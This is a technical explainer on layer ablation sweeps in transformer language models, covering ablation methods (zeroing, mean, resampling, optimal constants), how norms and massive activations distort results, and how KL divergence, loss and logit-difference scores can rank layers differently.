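# Layer ablation sweeps in transformer language models: finding where a task is computed, and when no single layer stands out

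## What a layer ablation sweep measures and what a processing hub would be

In a layer ablation sweep, an experimenter disables one layer of a neural network, usually a large language model, runs the network on a fixed set of inputs, and records how far its output moves from that of the intact network. The experimenter then restores the layer and repeats the process with the next one. The results form a curve with one point per layer, called the ablation profile. In some profiles, one layer or a narrow band of layers stands far above the rest, and researchers often interpret such a peak as the place where the model computes the task. A layer that actually had that role would be a processing hub. Other profiles are flat, with no layer standing out beyond measurement noise.

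Layer ablation sweeps are a method from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its output.

### From tokens to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Given a sequence of tokens, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando et al., 2024) explains step by step. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of $L$ layers, numbered from 0.

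Each layer (also called a block) has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions. It has several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then takes the weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors. In "The capital of France is", information about "France" can reach the last position only through attention. The MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

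Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Both add to it. With $x_l$ for the vector that enters layer $l$, the equations in Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, come down to

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l,$$

where $a_l$ is the attention output, computed from a rescaled copy of $x_l$, and $m_l$ is the MLP output, computed from a rescaled copy of $x_l + a_l$. Chaining the updates together gives the vector after the last layer:

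$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer's output cancels it.

After the last layer, the model rescales $x_L$ and multiplies it by an output matrix (the unembedding), which gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For example, if the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12.

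The additive design is what makes ablation easy. To skip layer $l$, one sets $x_{l+1} = x_l$, and the rest of the network still receives a vector of the right shape with everything the earlier layers put there. Without these skip connections the removal of a layer would probably break the model outright, as Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, point out. (Skipping is only one way to disable a layer; an experimenter can also replace its output with an average, for instance.)

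Skipping layer $l$ deletes one term from the sum and also changes the later terms, because every later sublayer receives a different input. A sweep therefore measures a total effect, which combines the layer's own contribution to the output (its direct effect) with the changes its absence causes in later layers. A layer can have a large total effect because it supplies the answer or because it supplies something routine that all the later layers depend on.

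### Scoring the change

If the task has right answers, the experimenter can count them and report the drop in accuracy. For arbitrary text the usual score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the two next-token distributions. With $P$ for the intact model's distribution and $Q$ for the ablated model's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

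where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome". The intact model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablated model 0.6 and 0.4. Then the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$. It would be zero if the distributions were identical. The order matters, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.311. And the score measures movement, not harm: an ablated model that put 0.99 on "Paris" would be more confident of the right answer than before and would still score about 0.14.

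For a whole response, one averages the divergence over tokens. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) does this, and at every step gives the ablated model the tokens that the intact model generated, not its own. Otherwise a single different word early on would lead to two different texts, and the later divergences would mostly reflect that difference.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a typical sweep of this kind in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They zeroed the output of each layer in turn, using a million tokens of general text, and recorded the KL divergence and how often the most probable token stayed the same. Their GPT-2 models range from 12 to 48 layers, so layer numbers can't be compared directly across models. Comparisons instead use relative depth, a layer's index divided by the index of the last layer, which runs from 0 to 1.

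### Why anyone wants to locate a computation

The oldest motive is to understand the model. Elhage and colleagues compare this work to reverse engineering a compiled program, and hope it will help explain safety problems that go unnoticed until a model has been in use for years. A coarse map of layers is only a modest start, but it can establish where to look. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) uses layer skipping for this purpose on models that take images as well as text. Skipping late layers raised the error rate on reasoning most, so the authors treat those layers as the reasoning region when they ask what reinforcement learning changed. They describe the regions as a frame of reference rather than exact boundaries.

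Editing is a more practical motive, because someone who wants to add or correct a fact in a model's weights has to choose which weights to change. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) removes layers one at a time from two 7-billion-parameter models to find the ones that matter most, and uses the results to guide where new knowledge should go. The models with a layer missing scored zero on grade-school maths and programming problems, so the paper measures the damage on two multiple-choice benchmarks instead. The profile therefore depends on which tasks can still be scored. The layer whose removal does the most damage also may not be the best place to edit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, cite earlier evidence that causal localization is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

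Steering means changing the residual stream while the model runs, typically by adding or removing one direction at a single layer, so it also requires choosing a layer. People who prune a model to make it smaller and faster look instead for layers they can remove with almost no effect. Csordás and colleagues mention earlier work that removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, though it did harm maths performance. Pruning only requires knowing that a layer is dispensable on the tasks of interest. The other uses require knowing more, because they assume that the peak layer does something specific for the task.

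### Four claims inside the word "hub"

The literature has no settled name for this kind of layer. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, use "critical layers" for those whose removal causes a substantial drop in performance. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same term but also takes these layers to be where the model works out from the examples in its prompt that the task is translation. Zhang and colleagues coined "cornerstone layers" for a few early sublayers whose removal reduces a model to guessing. These terms overlap but differ in meaning, and a reader cannot tell from the term alone how much has been tested.

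The idea of a processing hub combines claims that can fail separately. Here, $D_l(T)$ is the damage to task $T$ when layer $l$ is ablated, and $h$ is the supposed hub.

1. *Concentration*: few layers carry the damage. $D_h(T)$ is far larger than $D_l(T)$ for nearly all other layers.
2. *Specificity*: this task suffers more than controls. $D_h(T)$ is far larger than $D_h(C)$ for control tasks $C$ that the intact model can also do.
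3. *Stability*: the same layer comes out on top with new prompts for the task and with other methods of ablation.
4. *Sufficiency*: restoring what layer $h$ supplied restores the task.

A single sweep on a single task tests only concentration. Nepal and colleagues used a more careful design, zeroing each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in four versions of each model (the base model and three with different further training) and scoring two maths benchmarks. Accuracy collapsed at layer 23 in Qwen and mostly at layers 15 and 18 in Llama, with drops of 60 to 80%. These results show concentration, but removing layer 1 in Qwen, or the first two layers in Llama, left the models unable to produce coherent text. Judged by damage alone, those early layers are peaks too. Excluding them from the maths layers because removing them damages everything the model does is already an argument about specificity.

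To support that argument, Nepal and colleagues ran the same sweep on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and found that the largest drop for any layer was only 10 to 30%. They also report that Qwen still writes fluently without layer 23. These results are decent evidence that the layer is specific to maths, though factual recall is a rather easy control. Worked maths solutions are many tokens longer than trivia answers, so a small increase in the error rate per token would hurt the maths far more even if the layer had nothing to do with maths. A control task with equally long answers would be more convincing.

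Cornerstone layers are the clearest case of a few layers contributing much of a model's performance without being specific to one task. Zhang and colleagues estimated each sublayer's share of performance with Shapley values, a method from game theory that here averages what a sublayer adds to many combinations of other sublayers. In three models, the top three sublayers accounted for 29 to 37% of the total. In Llama 3 8B, these were the attention and MLP sublayers of layer 0 and the MLP of layer 1, and they mattered on all six tasks, from yes/no reading questions to physical common sense. Because the model needs these layers for all these tasks, their importance reveals little about any one task.

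Li and Subramani tested how often components that matter for one task also matter for unrelated ones. They studied circuits, which are sets of components that a scoring method picks out as responsible for a task. They built circuits of attention heads and whole MLP sublayers for six tasks in five models, then compared the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one scoring method and 5.4 under the other. With circuits of individual neurons, it rose to between 27 and 29 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 28 layers contain an MLP sublayer that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Ablating a layer removes its MLP and all its attention heads, so task-specific effects are likely to be hard to find at the level of layers. They may still exist, since *Rethinking Layer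 Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) finds that a layer's relevance can vary considerably from task to task.

The maths study found the same layers on both benchmarks, at all five levels of problem difficulty and in nearly all the versions of each model. But it ablated layers only by zeroing them, so it leaves open whether another kind of ablation would pick the same ones. Li and Subramani's results suggest that this is worth checking. Their component circuits were quite steady across examples, with a median of 78 to 89% of an example's circuit coming from a common set. But changing the scoring method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. The two scoring methods, applied to the same task in the same model, gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical, while circuits for two different tasks under one of those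 methods overlapped by 0.56.

A test of whether layer $h$ is sufficient has to start from a run that lost the answer in some way other than ablating $h$. If one ablates $h$ in an otherwise intact model and then restores its whole output, the original run returns whatever the layer does. Instead, one can change "France" to "Italy" in the prompt, so that the model predicts "Rome", and copy in layer $h$'s output from the "France" run. If the model then predicts "Paris", that output carried enough information to determine the answer. This method is called activation patching. Li and Subramani use "sufficiency" more strictly, to mean that the circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own, which no single layer of a deep transformer could plausibly do.

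### The semantic hub is a different idea

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word "hub", borrowed from the hub-and-spoke model in neuroscience. In that model, one region of the brain integrates meaning from regions devoted to single senses. Wu, Yu and colleagues hypothesize that a language model maps inputs of different kinds (English, Chinese, code, images, sound) into one shared representation space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together.

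In a test on 5,260 English-Chinese translation pairs, the middle-layer vectors of four models were clearly more similar for matching sentences than for sentences paired at random. Another test used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to vectors from intermediate layers to see which token each vector is closest to. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the vectors from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. Wu and colleagues also used English to change vectors in the shared space, and the output for other kinds of input changed predictably, so the model does use the space.

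A semantic hub in this sense spans many layers and serves many tasks. A model could have one even if each of those layers were dispensable on its own, because the vectors stay in the shared space when one layer is missing. An ablation sweep of such a model might well give a flat profile. A sharp peak at one layer would also not be evidence that languages share a representation there. The "causal hub" in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to a processing hub, since it is the layer or band of layers where an intervention most harms spatial reasoning.

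## Ways to remove a layer

A stable hub has to come out on top whichever way the experimenter ablates the layers. The methods differ mainly in what they put in place of a layer's output. Let $u_l = a_l + m_l$ be everything that layer $l$ adds to the residual stream at one token position, so that $x_{l+1} = x_l + u_l$ in the intact model. An ablation swaps $u_l$ for another vector $\tilde u_l$, and the later layers then run as usual on

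$$\tilde x_{l+1} = x_l + \tilde u_l.$$

### Skipping and zeroing

Skipping a layer, as already described, leaves $\tilde x_{l+1} = x_l$. Zero ablation sets both sublayer outputs to zero, $a_l = 0$ and $m_l = 0$, which gives

$$\tilde x_{l+1} = x_l + 0 + 0 = x_l.$$

Skipping a whole layer is the same as zeroing it if two conditions hold. First, the experimenter has to zero both sublayers, because an MLP left running would still compute an output from $x_l$. Second, the model has to be pre-norm, as most current language models are, meaning that sublayers normalise only the copy of the stream that they read. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm and normalised the stream after each addition. In a post-norm model, zeroing the sublayers leaves the normalisations in place, while skipping the layer removes them too.

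Zeroing the residual stream itself, $\tilde x_{l+1} = 0$, is much more drastic, because it erases the token embeddings and everything the earlier layers added. If the experimenter does this at all positions, the later layers receive the same input for every prompt, and the model makes the same prediction. A sweep of this kind would show performance collapsing at every layer and give no information about what any of them does. The mistake is easy to make because in many implementations the code for a layer returns $x_{l+1}$, which already includes the update, rather than $u_l$ alone.

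Replacing a layer's output with zeros is the easiest method, but zero isn't necessarily a neutral value for the model. Li and Subramani concede this about their own experiments, which zero the components they test. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, add that a zero output is usually unlike anything that occurred in training, unless the network's developers randomly dropped layers then.

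### Replacing the output with something else

Mean ablation replaces the layer's output with its average over a dataset of prompts $p'$:

$$\tilde u_l = \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u_l(p')].$$

Mean ablation replaces a layer's output with its average over many prompts. The later layers still receive whatever the layer adds to every prompt, and lose only what varies between prompts. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) computed a separate mean for each token position from 20,000 samples. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and the ablation removes nothing at that position. To avoid this, they pooled all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

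Resample ablation copies in the layer's output from another prompt, drawn at random:

$$\tilde u_l = u_l(p').$$

One donor prompt gives a noisy result, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 donors for each prompt and averaged the effects. Mean ablation instead averages the activations first and runs the model once. The two procedures can give quite different results because the later layers are nonlinear.

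Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant vector that does the least damage:

$$\tilde u_l = c^*, \qquad c^* = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}_p\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_p \,\|\, Q_{p,c})\big].$$

Here $P_p$ is the intact model's next-token distribution for prompt $p$, and $Q_{p,c}$ is the distribution when the layer outputs $c$ whatever the prompt. No formula gives $c^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same with 20 examples per step for up to 1,000 steps. However, it minimises the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task instead of the divergence from the intact model.

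None of these replacements depend on the prompt being tested, so they remove everything the layer computed about it. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Other methods remove only part of the information. Noise ablation runs the model on slightly corrupted embeddings and uses the resulting activations. Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement activation from a prompt that differs only in the relevant words, for example with "Mary" and "John" changed to two other names.

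### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of the information about the prompt that the component carried. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement, which can lead later layers to treat the prompt as a different one or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

Removing a component's information can change a model's output less than replacing it with the wrong information. Suppose a model has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It answers A with certainty to one input and B with certainty to the other. If the component's information vanished, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the intact output would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the experimenter instead copies in the component's value from the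 other input, the model gives the wrong answer with certainty and the divergence is infinite.

The example bears on a disagreement about resampling. McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled choice, since every value it inserts occurs naturally. But a natural value in the wrong prompt can still cause errors in later layers. Li and Janson also point out that a network's components almost determine one another, so changing just one nearly always creates a combination that the intact model would never produce. Their argument seems stronger when the goal is to measure how much a layer's information matters. Resampling is still useful when the experimenter can control how the donor prompts differ. In GPT-2 small, it did relatively little damage on prompts about the years of events, which all share one template. It did much more damage on prompts with varied sentence structures,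 where the donor's tokens did not line up with the original ones.

Among total ablations, optimal ablation does the least damage because it uses $c^*$, the constant defined to minimize damage. A random replacement's expected damage is the average over the constants it draws, which can't be lower than the damage from $c^*$. Since all total ablations delete the same information, any damage beyond that of $c^*$ must come from spoofing. In practice, gradient descent only approximates $c^*$, so the measured minimum may be a little too high.

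Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP sublayers of GPT-2 small in turn, using prompts that name two people and require the model to work out which of them received something. The average KL divergence was 0.0584 with zero ablation, 0.0559 with resampling, 0.0405 with the mean and 0.0035 with the optimal constant. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% of the damage that zeroing did, so spoofing accounted for almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation score.

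Spoofing doesn't inflate every component's score by the same factor, so a sweep may find the wrong peak. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best older measure when one can construct suitable prompts. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zeroing. Zeroing clearly orders the components differently from counterfactual ablation, though the latter isn't ground truth and these components are smaller than layers.

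The way of removing information can also change the shape of a curve over layers. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson hid the subject of factual prompts, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention sublayers at the last token. They measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back. When they hid the subject with random noise, the best group of five recovered 20.2%. With a trained constant, the group at layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The noise had flattened the curve from both ends. (This experiment restores layers and does not ablate them, so it is only indirect evidence about sweeps.)

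Optimal ablation has its own weaknesses. The trained constant might activate a route to the answer that the intact model does not use. Li and Janson think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping many unused mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. If a component always sends strong, exact information, there may also be no neutral constant to replace its output.

### Changed norms and lost constants

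Removing a layer also affects signals that the layer never touched, because later sublayers normalise what they read. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then rescales each entry by a learned factor:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{g_i x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}.$$

For example, suppose a stream has two entries and all $g_i = 1$. The vector is $(3, 0)$ before the layer, and the layer adds $(0, 4)$. The next sublayer receives $(3, 4)$ divided by its root mean square, 3.54, which gives $(0.85, 1.13)$. If the layer is skipped, the sublayer receives $(3, 0)$ divided by 2.12, or $(1.41, 0)$. The first entry is two thirds larger, even though the layer added nothing to it. Mean ablation only partly fixes this, because an average of vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than the typical vector. Resampling inserts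 an output of a length the layer normally produces.

A layer may therefore look important only because it writes long vectors. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in image models by comparing the removal of a block with a control disturbance of the same size. MambaVision combines attention with Mamba, a state-space model (SSM), which carries information forward in a recurrent state. At the attention positions, accuracy loss rose almost linearly with the size of the disturbance relative to the residual stream. The slope was 4.0 percentage points per unit of relative size for real removals and 5.4 for the control, so size alone accounts for much of the damage there. Removing one block does little harm in these vision models, so the result may not carry over to large peaks in language models. The control would be just as easy to run on language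 models.

Zeroing a layer can also create a misleading peak by deleting constants that the layer supplies. Most networks need certain fixed values that don't depend on the prompt. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in LLaMA2-7B. Of about 40,000 numbers in the residual stream of a short text, up to four are enormous, the largest around 10,000 times the median. They appear abruptly after the second layer and stay almost constant through most of the remaining layers, whatever the text.

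When Sun and colleagues set those four numbers to zero where they first appear, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same numbers to their mean values left perplexity at 5.47, and zeroing an equal number of ordinary activations did no harm.

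Skipping the layer that writes these constants would probably be just as destructive, and a sweep would then show a sharp early peak unrelated to processing the prompt. Mean ablation avoids this only if the mean keeps the constants at the right positions. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A mean over all positions would give every position a small share of them. A separate mean for each position would preserve the values at the first token but dilute the others, because the first full stop comes at a different place in each text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up on more models, computes one mean for starting tokens and another for the rest. Li and Janson avoid part of the problem by never ablating the padding token at the start of every prompt, which carries no information about the prompt.

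### Comparisons across models

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared zero, mean and resample ablation with a method of their own, peak ablation. It replaces each neuron's activation with its most common value. To find that value, they sort the neuron's activations on a dataset into bins of width $\epsilon$ and take the midpoint of the fullest bin:

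$$\tilde y_i = y_{k_{\max}} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2},$$

where $y_{k_{\max}}$ is the lower edge of that bin. They reason that a neuron rests at some default value when the prompt contains nothing it responds to, and that the mode is a better estimate of this value than the mean when the distribution is lopsided or has two peaks.

Their neurons are entries in the outputs of attention heads, before the last matrix multiplication. They removed a random half of them throughout each model and measured how often its top prediction was still correct. OPT and Mistral predict the next token, RoBERTa fills in masked tokens, and ViT classifies images. Pochinkov and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

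| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.05 | 44.54 | 42.39 | 41.77 | 25.97–29.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.05 | 51.30 | 49.71 | 48.03 | 17.93–27.01 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.04 | 52.55 | 51.10 | 48.69 | 16.10–24.83 |
| ViT Base | 80.32 | 47.72 | 48.65 | 48.65 | 39.29 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three text models, but its lead over mean ablation was at most 2.2 points. In OPT, the difference between mean and zero ablation was smaller than the variation between random selections of neurons. The ranking also changed in some cases. With 90% of the neurons removed, RoBERTa scored lower under peak ablation (6.37%) than under zero ablation (11.20%).

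Resampling did far worse in Pochinkov and colleagues' tests, but their donor inputs were random characters, random tokens or text generated by OPT (random pixels for ViT). McGrath and colleagues took their donors from the same dataset as the prompt, which disrupts the model much less. Pochinkov and colleagues also removed neurons at random across the whole model, so their results show how much extra noise each replacement adds, but not which one would rank the layers correctly.

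For small targeted ablations, zero ablation and mean ablation often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removes five attention heads important for maths from Llama-3.1-8B. Zero ablation lowered the score on grade-school maths problems by 40.6% and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%, a difference well within the variation between samples. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on individual units that matter for grammar. The correlation between the drops under the two methods was 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

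Zeroing and mean ablation give highly correlated results in the five families because the mean activations there are almost zero, so both methods insert nearly the same values. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation. In GPT-2, the means are often well away from zero. An experimenter can check for this before a sweep by comparing the length of each layer's mean output with the length of its typical output. If the mean is not negligible, a peak found only by zeroing is suspect.

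### Which part of the layer, and at which tokens

Instead of removing the whole layer, an experimenter can remove one sublayer. Without attention, the layer's output becomes

$$\tilde x_{l+1} = x_l + m_l(x_l),$$

and without the MLP it becomes $\tilde x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l$. The damage from these two ablations need not add up to the damage from skipping the layer. Removing attention also changes what the MLP in the same layer reads, and one sublayer may partly make up for the loss of the other.

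*PragWorld* (2025), a benchmark of how well models follow small changes in a conversation, zeroes the MLP in Phi-3.5 one layer at a time. Accuracy fell without the MLP of layer 2, 9 or 16. It rose without that of layer 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 or 31, which *PragWorld* interprets as a sign that these layers carry spurious signals. They may, but accuracy can also rise because an ablation happens to shift the model's bias toward particular answers. Zeroing only MLPs does not test the attention sublayers.

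Hybrid models make it harder to choose what to remove. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removes one component from one layer at a time in a Qwen and a Falcon model. The Qwen model puts linear attention and ordinary attention in different layers, while the Falcon model runs attention and an SSM in parallel within each layer. A Falcon layer still has working attention after its SSM is removed, but a Qwen layer without its attention has no way to move information between tokens. The heights of the two models' profiles are therefore not directly comparable.

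The experimenter also has to choose which token positions to ablate. Ablating a layer at all positions removes everything it does. Ablating it only at the last position, as McGrath and colleagues did on 1,209 factual prompts, leaves its output at earlier tokens in place. In "The capital of France is", a layer that adds facts about France at the token "France" could then look dispensable, because later attention sublayers can still read its output there. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which studies models of protein sequences, instead follows Csordás and colleagues in skipping the layer up to a random position and measuring the effect only after that position, so any change has to come through attention to the altered tokens.

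The details of how components are ablated can change a conclusion. In the original test of a known circuit in GPT-2 small, researchers mean-ablated every component outside the circuit at specific token positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) instead ablates the connections between components, again at specific positions, the median recovery is well above 100%. Resampling whole components gives systematically lower scores than mean ablation.

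When the model generates text, it runs once for each new token, and the experimenter can disable the layer at one step or at every step. Disabling it at one step shows what the layer contributes to that token, while disabling it at every step lets errors accumulate. If ablation gives each token an independent 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a five-token answer avoids such errors with probability $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$ and a 200-token solution with probability $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. The experimenter can also leave the layer on while the model processes the prompt and disable it only during generation, so that later steps can still attend to the representations of the prompt that the layer helped compute.

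### The algorithm and its cost

For a model with $L$ layers and a fixed set of texts, the sweep runs as follows.

1. Choose the unit to remove, the token positions and the replacement.
2. Prepare the replacement. Skipping needs no preparation. For mean ablation, average each layer's output over a reference dataset. For resampling, save the outputs from the donor prompts. For optimal ablation, train a constant for each layer separately.
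3. Run the intact model on a text. Save its next-token distributions and the vectors $x_l$ entering each layer.
4. For each $l$ from 0 to $L-1$, load $x_l$, form $\tilde x_{l+1} = x_l + \tilde u_l$, and run layers $l+1$ to $L-1$ and the output matrix.
5. Compute how far the result lies from the intact output, with accuracy, KL divergence or another measure.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for all the texts, average the scores for each layer, and plot them against $l$.

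The natural unit of cost is one layer evaluated on one text. If the experimenter starts every ablated run from the beginning, the intact run costs $L$ evaluations and each of the $L$ ablated runs costs $L-1$, since the skipped layer costs nothing. The total is $L + L(L-1) = L^2$. But the layers before the ablated one compute exactly what they did in the intact run, so step 4 reuses the saved vectors and evaluates only the $L-1-l$ layers that follow. The total falls to

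$$L + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}(L-1-l) = L + \frac{L(L-1)}{2} = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}.$$

For 32 layers this is 528 evaluations instead of 1,024, and for 80 layers it is 3,240 instead of 6,400. The saved vectors for a text of 1,000 tokens take up about 262 megabytes of memory in a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, at two bytes per number.

The choice of replacement can affect the amount of compute more than caching does. With 15 donors per text, a cached sweep of 32 layers takes $32 + 15 \times 496 = 7{,}472$ layer evaluations per text. Optimal ablation with the *MIB* settings can need 20,000 training examples for each layer before the sweep starts. Caching also helps much less when the ablated model generates its own text. After the first token that differs from the intact model's output, the saved vectors no longer match the text, so each ablated model has to run nearly in full for every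 remaining token.

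## Measuring the change in output and reading the profile

After running the ablated models, the experimenter has to reduce each change in output to a single number. Two reasonable scores can rank the same layers in opposite orders. For example, suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "Paris", "Rome" and "the" (as in "the city of Paris"). The probabilities in this table are invented.

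| | "Paris" | "Rome" | "the" | KL divergence | Loss increase | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.350 | | | |
| Layer A skipped | 0.200 | 0.017 | 0.783 | 0.43 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Layer B skipped | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 2.20 |

The loss increase is $\ln P(\text{Paris}) - \ln Q(\text{Paris})$, the drop in the log-probability of the right token. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, so the difference equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities:

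$$z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}} = \ln \frac{p_{\text{Paris}}}{p_{\text{Rome}}}.$$

Skipping layer A does no real harm, because it only makes the model more likely to phrase its answer as "the city of Paris". Skipping layer B removes most of the model's preference for Paris over Rome. Yet A scores twice as high as B on KL divergence and nearly three times as high on loss, and of the three scores only the logit difference ranks B first. A multiple-choice question with Paris and Rome as the options would show no damage from skipping either layer, because the model would still prefer Paris.

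### What each score leaves out

KL divergence adds up changes across the whole vocabulary, so it rises when ablation changes the model's wording or style as well as when the model loses the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations carry the name of the landmark, but also the information that the text is English and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Ablating them changes the output if the prediction depends on any of this information.

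The earlier example, in which ablation makes a model surer of its answer, is realistic. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) ablated single directions in the residual stream of Gemma models. In one analysis, the probability of the model's original top token rose in 46% of the measurements.

The loss increase depends only on the token that actually comes next in a reference text. If the intact model wrote that text by sampling from $P$, the expected loss increase is exactly the KL divergence:

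$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}\big[\ln P(t) - \ln Q(t)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q).$$

KL divergence and the change in loss can differ on text that people wrote, and the loss can even fall when a layer is missing. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) compares KL divergence with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, for choosing which layers to patch between a student model and its teacher. They performed similarly on classification tasks, but KL divergence gave more consistent results on generation. Both scores are usually averaged over all the tokens in a text, most of which may have nothing to do with the task.

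The logit difference ignores every token except two. If skipping a layer made the model reply in another language, the logit difference would not change as long as "Paris" and "Rome" became less likely by the same factor. It also requires prompts with an obvious wrong answer, but it does not saturate. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small after swapping a name in the prompt. Two heads were already known to make the right answer less likely. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both, but the probability of the right answer detected only one. A likely reason is that a probability near zero cannot fall much further. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers the logit difference to counting flipped predictions in its patching experiments.

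Accuracy registers damage only when an answer flips, and it stops falling once the model is guessing. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* corrects for chance with the score

$$R_l = 1 - \frac{\max(A_l - r,\, 0)}{A - r},$$

where $A$ is the intact model's accuracy, $A_l$ its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ the accuracy expected from guessing. The intact model has to do better than chance for the score to make sense. With four options, $r$ is 25%, so a fall from 65% to 45% gives $R_l = 0.5$. Any layer whose removal brings the model down to chance gets a score of 1, which means that accuracy can't rank the most destructive layers. The score is negative when removing a layer helps. For example, removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on a set of maths problems and lowered it by about 6% on a set of coding instructions.

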